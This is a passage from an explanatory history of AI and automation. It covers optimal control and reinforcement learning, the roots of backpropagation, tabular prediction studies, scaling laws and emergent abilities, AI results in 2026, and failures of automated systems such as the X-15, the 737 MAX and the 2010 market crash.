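In *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (1972), McCausland showed that the numbers in these fractions belong to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The fractions in the middle column approach 0.618.

If the task has no end, the designer can find the limit directly. Call the lowest future cost Px². It must equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next state:

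Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

The best u is −P/(1 + P) × x. Putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + 1, so P is 1.618 and the best rule is u = −0.618x. From 10 metres off course, the total cost is about 162, compared with 200 for correcting the whole error at once and about 167 for halving it at every step.

In an earlier paper, Sutton compares dynamic programming with the search methods of symbolic AI. The two are similar, but dynamic programming considers one action at a time rather than a whole sequence. This helps when the outcome of each action is uncertain, because the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous.

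### Finding the same rule by trial

The designer needed to know that the next state is x + u. A program that doesn't know this could estimate the equation from data and then do the designer's calculation. Control engineers call this an indirect method. Reinforcement learning is usually direct: the program learns which actions are good without building a model of the system. Sutton and colleagues traced its roots to theories of animal learning and presented it as a way of doing optimal control that takes little computation when nobody has an accurate model.

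Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, gave a direct method for a class of problems that includes the boat. The program starts with a rule that works passably, such as u = −0.5x. It then estimates Q(x, u), the total cost of taking action u now and following the rule afterwards. For this kind of problem, Q always has the form ax² + 2bxu + cu², so the program has only three numbers to find. It tries some actions and records what happens:

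| State | Action | Next state | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In each trial, Q for the state and action must equal the cost of the step plus Q for the next state under the old rule. The first trial therefore gives 3a − 3b + 0.75c = 5. The three equations give a = 8/3, b = 5/3 and c = 8/3. The action with the lowest Q is −(b/c) × x, so the new rule is u = −0.625x. Another round of trials improves the rule to u = −0.6181x, which is almost exactly the designer's answer.

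The program has to experiment, because if it always followed its old rule, each trial would produce a multiple of the same equation and it could not solve for three unknowns. Bradtke's program added random variation to its actions and fitted the coefficients of Q by least squares. He tested it on a simulated flexible beam described by 20 numbers, for which Q has 231 coefficients. After eight rounds of 500 steps, the rule was as close to the best one as the computer's precision allowed.

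Bradtke also tried a shortcut that estimates Q for the best rule directly instead of improving one rule at a time. He applied it to the boat problem with future costs discounted by 10% per step, which changes the best rule to about u = −0.59x. The equations then had a second solution, u = 1.7x, which steers the boat further off course at every step. The program could reach either solution, depending on its starting estimates.

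The shortcut is a version of Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It normally uses rewards instead of costs, and updates its estimate after each step:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β × [r + γ × max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward for action a, x′ is the next state, b stands for any action available there, γ is the discount and β is the step size. Like the Widrow-Hoff rule, this update adds a step size times an error. But part of the target here is the program's own estimate of future reward, while Widrow and Hoff had a correct answer to compare with.

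Watkins proved that the estimates converge on the right values if the program stores a separate entry for every combination of state and action and keeps trying them all. Such a table soon becomes too large to use. With ten possible values for each of the beam's 20 numbers, it would need 10²⁰ entries for each action, a problem that Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Programs therefore use a formula or neural network instead of the table, but Sutton and colleagues warned that nobody knew how far the guarantee still held.

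### Backpropagation before neural networks

The method for training deep networks first appeared in work on flight paths. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 described how to use gradient descent to improve a process with many stages. *Conserved Quantities of Optimal Continuous-Thrust Trajectories in A Central Gravitational Field* (2026) describes how the space race and digital computers then spread optimal control through aerospace, including the Apollo missions. A textbook by Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho became a standard reference for engineers.

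To plan a flight, an engineer divides it into stages and guesses a steering angle for each. A computer simulates the flight and finds how far it misses the target. It then works backwards from the last stage to the launch, calculating how a small change in position or speed at each stage would alter the miss. It uses the result for each stage to calculate the result for the stage before. The engineer now knows how each steering angle affects the miss and can adjust all the angles by gradient descent.

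Backpropagation is the same procedure with layers in place of stages, weights in place of steering angles and the network's error in place of the miss. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by a weight. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Because the second layer multiplies by 3, any change in the first weight changes the output three times as much. The computer gets that factor of 3 from the second layer and passes it back to the first.

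This saves a lot of computation. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the backward pass calculates one number per unit instead of adding up the effects along every path through the network. A network with ten fully connected layers of 100 units has 1,000 units but 10²⁰ such paths.

Schmidhuber's history shows how gradually the method left control engineering. Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis gave an efficient version for any network of calculations, without mentioning neural networks. Most neural network researchers took no notice of backpropagation until 1986. *KPFlow* (2025) credits early work by Yann LeCun and colleagues with showing that backpropagation is mathematically equivalent to the method from control theory.

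Researchers still use the connection between control theory and neural networks. *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2025) treats the weights of each layer as control settings and proves that backpropagation is an approximate form of dynamic programming. But a flight planner usually needs a good path from one starting point, whereas a network has to use the same weights for millions of examples and also do well on new ones. Control theory explains how to calculate the adjustments to the weights, but not why the trained network works on examples that weren't in its training data.

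### What control theory can guarantee

Under the rule u = −0.618x, the boat's next state is always 0.382 times the present one, so the error shrinks towards zero from any starting point. This proves that the rule is stable. The designer can also calculate how wrong the assumptions can be before the rule fails. If the rudder is twice as powerful as assumed, the next state is −0.236x and the error still shrinks. The rule works until the rudder is about 3.2 times as powerful as assumed. Delay is more dangerous, because with readings two steps old the boat can swing from side to side forever in a ten-step cycle, and with readings three steps old the swings grow.

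Engineers can prove similar things about many nonlinear machines using a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a quantity, like energy, that is zero at the target and falls at every step anywhere else. For the boat, the future cost of 1.618x² is such a quantity. Researchers have applied the method to small neural networks used as controllers, with software checking that the quantity falls throughout a chosen region. The check becomes much harder as the number of variables grows, and it still requires an equation for the machine being controlled.

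A coding agent meets hardly any of these conditions. Nobody has an equation for how a company's software and its users will respond to a change in the code. The task "Find out why users are being logged out" does not define a distance from the target that could shrink at each step. Engineers also cannot check a large language model's response to every text it might receive. Even if they could prove that the agent always settled on a result and stopped, they would not know whether that result was correct.

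The guarantees for learning are also limited. Bradtke's proof requires a system the controller can steer, a starting rule that is already stable, and sufficiently varied experiments. His own random experiments did not meet the last condition, although they worked well. He also mentions Gerald Tesauro's 1992 program, which taught itself to play championship-level backgammon using a neural network that no existing proof covered. A missing guarantee is therefore not evidence that a system will fail, but its users have to rely on tests instead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, still describes a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as "future work".

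Rodemann and Bailie have extended some guarantees to programs that choose or label part of their own training data. One example is a model that predicts pipeline failures from a pipe's age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled cases and adds cases it labelled itself, one at a time. After 100 additions, its average error on new cases is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.187 higher than its error on the training data. To keep the gap below 0.2, the operator has to stop after 153 additions.

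This guarantee covers a system with feedback, because the model affects the data it learns from next. It holds only if the original cases are a random sample and the program changes the data in a sufficiently restricted way. Two of Rodemann and Bailie's stronger theorems, which compare the model with the best one available, do not apply to neural networks with several layers. All of their results concern prediction errors, so they would not limit what an agent does with a command line.

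## What can recent systems do that older models could not?

Recent AI systems can write software, prove theorems and follow instructions for tasks nobody designed them to do. But they are often little better than logistic regression at predicting what will happen to a person from a table of facts. How much they improve on older models depends largely on whether people have already reduced the problem to a few well-chosen columns of numbers.

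### Where simple formulas hold up

Researchers usually judge a medical risk model by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who later develops the illness than to a random patient who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and a newer method, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, to predict the same medical outcome. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

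The studies contained 282 usable comparisons. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference between the old and new methods was zero. In the other 137, the newer methods did better, by about the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and 0.81. Many of these studies had weak or unclear testing procedures. Some researchers adjusted their model on the same patients they later used to test it. That mistake raises a flexible method's score more than a simple formula's, because the flexible method can fit more of the chance patterns in the data.

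The average difference of zero has a margin of error. Where logistic regression scored 0.75, the newer methods could have averaged anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The review also has little bearing on deep learning. Only three of the 26 studies that used neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer, and Christodoulou and colleagues left out models that made predictions from images or signals.

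A contest among sociologists and data scientists gave complex methods a better chance. For the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 160 teams received 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the rest for scoring. The score was

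R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always guessing the training average)

If guessing the average leaves a total squared error of 100 and the model leaves 80, R² is 0.2. Perfect predictions score 1.

The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only somewhat better than a linear or logistic regression with four inputs an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

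The teams also tended to mispredict outcomes for the same families. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, which suggests that the data lacked whatever made those families unusual. Later work gives little support to the objection that about 2,000 families with known outcomes were too few for complex methods to learn from when each had nearly 13,000 variables. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) trained thousands of models for each of hundreds of life outcomes and still found that they predicted poorly. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reached a similar conclusion even with registers that cover a full population.

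COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, has had the same kind of test. It draws on 137 facts about a defendant. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate. The inputs were age and number of earlier convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time about whether each of 1,000 real defendants would commit another crime within two years. Volunteers recruited online, who read short descriptions of the defendants and presumably had no legal experience, were right 67% of the time when Dressel and Farid pooled their answers.

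Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, nearly reproduced the volunteers' result under the original conditions, in which people learned after each guess whether it was right. But the formulas beat the people on all three of the other sets of cases they tried. For violent crime, COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, while people who got no feedback were right 60% of the time.

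But only 11% of these defendants were arrested again for violence, so predicting that nobody would be arrested would also be right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked people by risk. In one group, the half whom volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% of them when ranked by a commercial checklist and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression. The two-input formula's near-tie with COMPAS shows that extra inputs can add very little, but it is not a reason to prefer unaided judgement.

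### Pretrained models for tables

The medical review, the Fragile Families Challenge and the COMPAS studies all predate a new kind of method for making predictions from tables. For years the strongest general method was the boosted tree, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases. It returns predictions in a single pass without changing its weights, whereas a logistic regression has to be fitted afresh for every table.

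*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, says that over the past year models of this kind have overtaken boosted trees on standard tests with small and medium-sized tables, and that the new version can handle a million rows. Some outside results also favor these models over boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan datasets.

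Medical results are less impressive. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version, TabPFN 2.5, with twelve established methods on twelve tasks. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 AUC, and it typically took more than five times as long to run. The comparison put TabPFN at some disadvantage, because it was measured on each task against whichever of the twelve methods scored highest, and the highest of twelve scores is partly due to luck.

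Ranking patients correctly is also not enough if a doctor wants to act on a predicted risk, which must then match how often such patients have the illness. Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. In 44 of 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's estimates were about as close to the true risks as those from a version of logistic regression designed for rare events. TabPFN-3.5 did better in the other four, all of which had only 200 patients and an illness that affected 3% of them.

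Ebrahim set wide margins for calling two methods equivalent, so in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model could at best have counted as equivalent to the regression. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the three pretrained models Ebrahim tested were clearly closer to the truth than the regression in 25% to 38% of cases and clearly further away in none. They seem to be a modest improvement, but they did not solve an old problem. On real data, every model gave wrong risks when applied to a population where the illness was more common or less common, until Ebrahim corrected it using data from 500 local patients.

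Pretraining appears to matter more than depth. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main layers in each of eight such models with a single linear calculation. Across 171 datasets, the median loss in AUC was at most 0.002, and one of the halved models still outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees. When they kept only one layer, the largest average loss across six of the models came on a puzzle whose answer is a logical rule combining several columns. Ordinary tables seldom seem to require such step-by-step combination.

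*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* describes machine learning as clearly superior for medical images and text, but its gains on clinical tables as inconsistent. This is partly because people have already chosen and recorded much of the relevant information in a table. A column headed "missed court dates" contains a clerk's records and reflects somebody's judgement that missed dates matter, whereas a photograph has no such columns.

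### From raw data to instructions

A logistic regression can take a photograph's pixels as inputs. But if the photographer moves the camera slightly, a cat's ear lands on different pixels, and a weight that was useful for the old position no longer helps. Engineers therefore used to write programs to measure edges, corners and textures, and then train a simple model on those measurements.

Deep networks learn the measurements as well. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network that won that year's image recognition contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed measurements. Researchers have since applied the same approach to X-rays and satellite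 pictures without designing new measurements, though they did need new labelled examples.

Language models reduced the need for new examples too. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 by giving it a few solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one. GPT-3 often solved it correctly, with no change to its weights. The same network answered trivia questions, did simple sums and corrected grammar. TabPFN works in a similar way, but only with tables, and it has no information about what the columns mean. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* argues that this information becomes crucial when there are only tens or hundreds of cases. A language model's training text contains many uses of a term like "kidney failure", so the model has information about the term before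 it is given any patient data.

GPT-3 was still awkward to use, because it might respond to a request with more requests of the same sort instead of an answer. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained it further, using answers people had written and their rankings of the model's outputs. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

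Some older programs could also follow instructions in English. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could put a particular block in a box when asked, and could answer questions about why it had moved another. It could handle only requests about a simulated world of blocks, whose objects and rules Winograd had written into the program. Later phone assistants covered more subjects, but largely by matching each request to one of the actions their programmers had prepared.

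Connecting a language model to tools allowed it to do more with an instruction. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can write a short program that gets the right answer. A thermostat also operates a tool, a boiler, but an engineer wired the two together for one purpose. A coding agent investigating why users are being logged out may search the files, read an error message, and write a small new test.

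Recent models can also complete longer tasks. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) reports the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes half of the time. This length is estimated by fitting a logistic curve, the formula Berkson used for insecticides, to the model's successes and failures. It was a few seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about an hour for the best model of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

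### Scaling laws and older learning curves

Developers were willing to pay for larger models because they could partly predict the results. Statisticians have long known that the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as much data cuts the error by about two-thirds. Researchers found that the errors of machine learning models often shrink in a similarly regular way, though usually more slowly.

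In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs, including Vladimir Vapnik, put this to practical use. *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence* describes test error as a + b/nᶜ, where n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and c depend on the model and the task. The team could train several models on small samples, extend each curve, and then train only the model with the lowest predicted error on the full data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) reports curves of much the same form for translation, speech, images and text.

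Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to the size of the network and the amount of computing, with trends that in some cases held over more than seven powers of ten. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of pieces of text it was trained on. The constant 1.69 is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model, much like the figure Shannon estimated for English by asking people to guess letters. Multiplying the number of weights by ten cuts the middle term by a little more than half.

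DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion weights on 300 billion pieces of text. For Gopher, the last two terms are 0.052 and 0.251, so L is about 1.99, and most of the avoidable error comes from too little text. The formula suggested a smaller model trained on more text would do better with roughly the same amount of computing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Its last two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which lowers L to about 1.94.

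With that seemingly small improvement, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam on which Gopher had scored 60%. Nobody could have predicted that score from the formula. Similarly, OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final training error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

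The constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found noticeably different values, including an exponent of about 0.37 for data instead of 0.28. The word "law" overstates the status of a curve that researchers fitted to experiments and cannot derive for real networks. The curve describes pre-training on text. Reinforcement learning and extra computing at the time of use, which account for many recent gains, need separate curves.

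### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities do not seem to improve smoothly as models grow, even when the average error falls smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, Brown and colleagues' model with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of sums right, while the one with 175 billion got about 80%.

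Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has four digits, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and the researcher gives credit only when all four are right:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all four right |
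|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits shows up as a jump from getting almost no sums right to getting most of them right. Much of the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

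Their explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but the jump still matters. Three correct digits out of four are no use to someone who needs the right total, and a program with one wrong character may not run. The same calculation applies to agents. If a task fails as soon as one step fails, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful.

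The choice of score cannot explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their pre-training error instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain point, and then improved, even when measured with smoother scores. Sudden changes also occur inside networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports a short period early in training when small transformers develop a mechanism for continuing patterns that occurred earlier in a text. The change appears as a bump in the training error curve.

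The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues accepted that scores on particular tests are difficult to forecast. They explained that a model's result on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it gives to the right answer and on how it divides the rest among the particular wrong ones, which may not change in any regular way as models grow. So when smooth progress does underlie a sudden jump in scores, it is often easier to find afterwards than to use as a warning. The original dispute is also partly out of date, because it concerned graphs of ability against the size of a pre-trained model. Developers now add so much training after pre-training that two models of the same size may have quite different abilities.

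### The state of AI ability in late 2026

Recent systems have helped solve major open problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) also reports a dispute over credit between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The Riemann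 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for planning under limits such as a fixed budget. In early December, Quanta Magazine described another famous problem, P versus NP, as still open. It asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

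Computers had settled open mathematical questions before. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. EQP descended from the theorem provers of symbolic AI, and McCune supplied its axioms and search settings. The systems of 2026 are general language models that also translate letters and repair websites. EQP could not have read a paper on fluid flow, written a program to test an idea, or moved on to a problem in optimization.

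Results in software are strong but more mixed. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, launched a test called *FrontierCode 2.0*. It scores a change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it, which is a stricter standard than whether the program runs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. A low score can also reflect the difficulty of a new test, because developers release harder tests when models have largely solved the old ones. A score near 50% in 2026 therefore represents much more difficult work than the same score did in 2024.

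METR has also examined how far AI is speeding up AI development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can only partly check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also leaves out vaguer work, such as deciding which questions are worth studying, where progress is harder to measure.

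### Changes of degree and changes of kind

A new system can differ from older ones in degree, by doing better at something they could already do to some extent, or in kind, by doing something no older system could do at all. TabPFN's gains over boosted trees are of degree, since both produce a probability from a table and an analyst can compare the two on one graph. Google's tables of word counts and today's language models also differ in degree when measured by their error in predicting the next piece of text. The length of task that models can complete has doubled steadily, which suggests gradual change too, and no single date separates the model that could manage a minute's work from the one that could manage a day's.

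A sceptic can also find an older example of almost every separate ability. SHRDLU followed instructions, EQP proved an open conjecture, and thermostats have always acted on the world. On this view, recent systems do the same things for longer, with fewer mistakes and on more subjects.

Recent systems arguably differ in kind from older ones because a single system combines these abilities and does not need to be rebuilt for each new job. Older programs had fixed uses, so making a chess program translate meant writing a translation program. A user of a language model only has to ask, even for something its developers never considered. Sun and colleagues see a sign of this change in the word "model", which used to mean a model of something, such as rents or the weather. They point out that the most advanced language models are not obviously models of anything in that sense, particularly after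 the later stages of training.

Google's word-count model of 2007 was larger than GPT-3 and drew on far more text than the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) GPT-3 was trained on. Yet GPT-3 could do sums and answer questions from a few examples, while the word-count model could do little except estimate how likely a string of words was. Scale could not produce these abilities without a different design, which counts against the idea that language models are the old methods with more data.

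GPT-2 already showed some of this generality in 2019, though it did most tasks badly, so the change need not have happened all at once. Generality may have begun as a weak and unreliable property of language models that scale and later training made useful. A historian could then see a change of degree in the performance curves, and an employer could see a change of kind because one program can now do a day's work in several departments, without their evidence conflicting.

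AI's part in its own development is harder to classify. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can translate an improved version of itself. But people still had to think of the improvements. Anthropic said in its November 2026 stock market filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If METR is right about the cause of the faster progress, AI systems have already begun to do some of the research. A doubled rate of progress is still a difference of degree. It would be more than that if each generation of models sped up work on the next by a growing amount, but one assessment at one company is too little to show whether that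 is happening.

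## What harm did automated systems do before they were called AI?

Automated systems caused fatal air crashes, a stock market panic and hundreds of thousands of false debts while most people still called them flight controls, trading programs or data matching. Official inquiries have described several of these failures in detail. The systems ranged from a flight controller that adjusted its own settings to a program that divided people's yearly income by 26.

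### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 and reached 4,519 miles per hour. In dense air, a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply, while near the edge of space a large movement did almost nothing. A control loop with one fixed gain, or strength of response, could not suit both conditions. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically. The controller raised each gain until it detected a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then lowered the gain a little.

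On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the third aircraft to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to spark, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments. Controllers on the ground acknowledged them but went on with the planned experiments, although their own data had also become erratic. The plane drifted off its heading. Adams's main display had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken the rarely used one for the usual one. A controller told him he was doing "real good", and less than a minute later Adams reported that he was in a spin.

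The plane came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and diving steeply. As it fell into denser air, the MH-96 should have lowered the gains, but the control surfaces began to swing back and forth as far and as fast as they could go, and this oscillation kept the gains from coming down. The plane broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams. Engineers had already known that the controller tended to oscillate when its gain was near maximum.

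Accounts differ on how much to blame the controller. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that worked only in conditions close to those its designers had assumed. Barshi and colleagues agree that the oscillation destroyed the plane, but they trace the accident to the experiment, which nobody had tested properly before installing it. They think Adams would very likely have survived if the ground controllers had aborted the flight when they saw the malfunctions. He could probably also have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

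The changes after the crash concerned people more than the controller. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, NASA gave the control room a live display of the plane's attitude and heading, and the accident board recommended screening future pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only fatal flight accident to a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have used such controllers, so this is weak evidence that they are safe.

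### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes was much simpler than the MH-96. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from a single sensor, although the plane had two. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots countered this and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

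The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two flights of the same Lion Air plane in October 2018. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the first flight, the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not log that they had used the switches. The next day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

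An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, reported that the plane's left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right one.

In both crashes, MCAS worked as specified but acted on a false sensor reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and the Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. Their final report lists nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) quotes one investigator as saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Nobody can test this for all nine, but the previous day's flight is good evidence for one. The plane had the same faulty sensor and software on that flight, but a pilot recognised the problem, and that was enough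 to save the plane.

The House committee's Democratic majority staff blamed Boeing's engineers and managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff replied that two crashes of a compliant plane in less than five months showed that the rules needed fixing.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle rose too high, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train on MCAS in a simulator.

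### The market crash of 6 May 2010

A joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission explains how a selling program helped set off the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the main American share index. The program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale was progressing.

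The rule limits sales when the market is quiet, but trading volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900. If the firms that bought those contracts start passing them back and forth, volume might double to 20,000, and the program would then sell 1,800 even though demand had not grown. Something like this happened that afternoon. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

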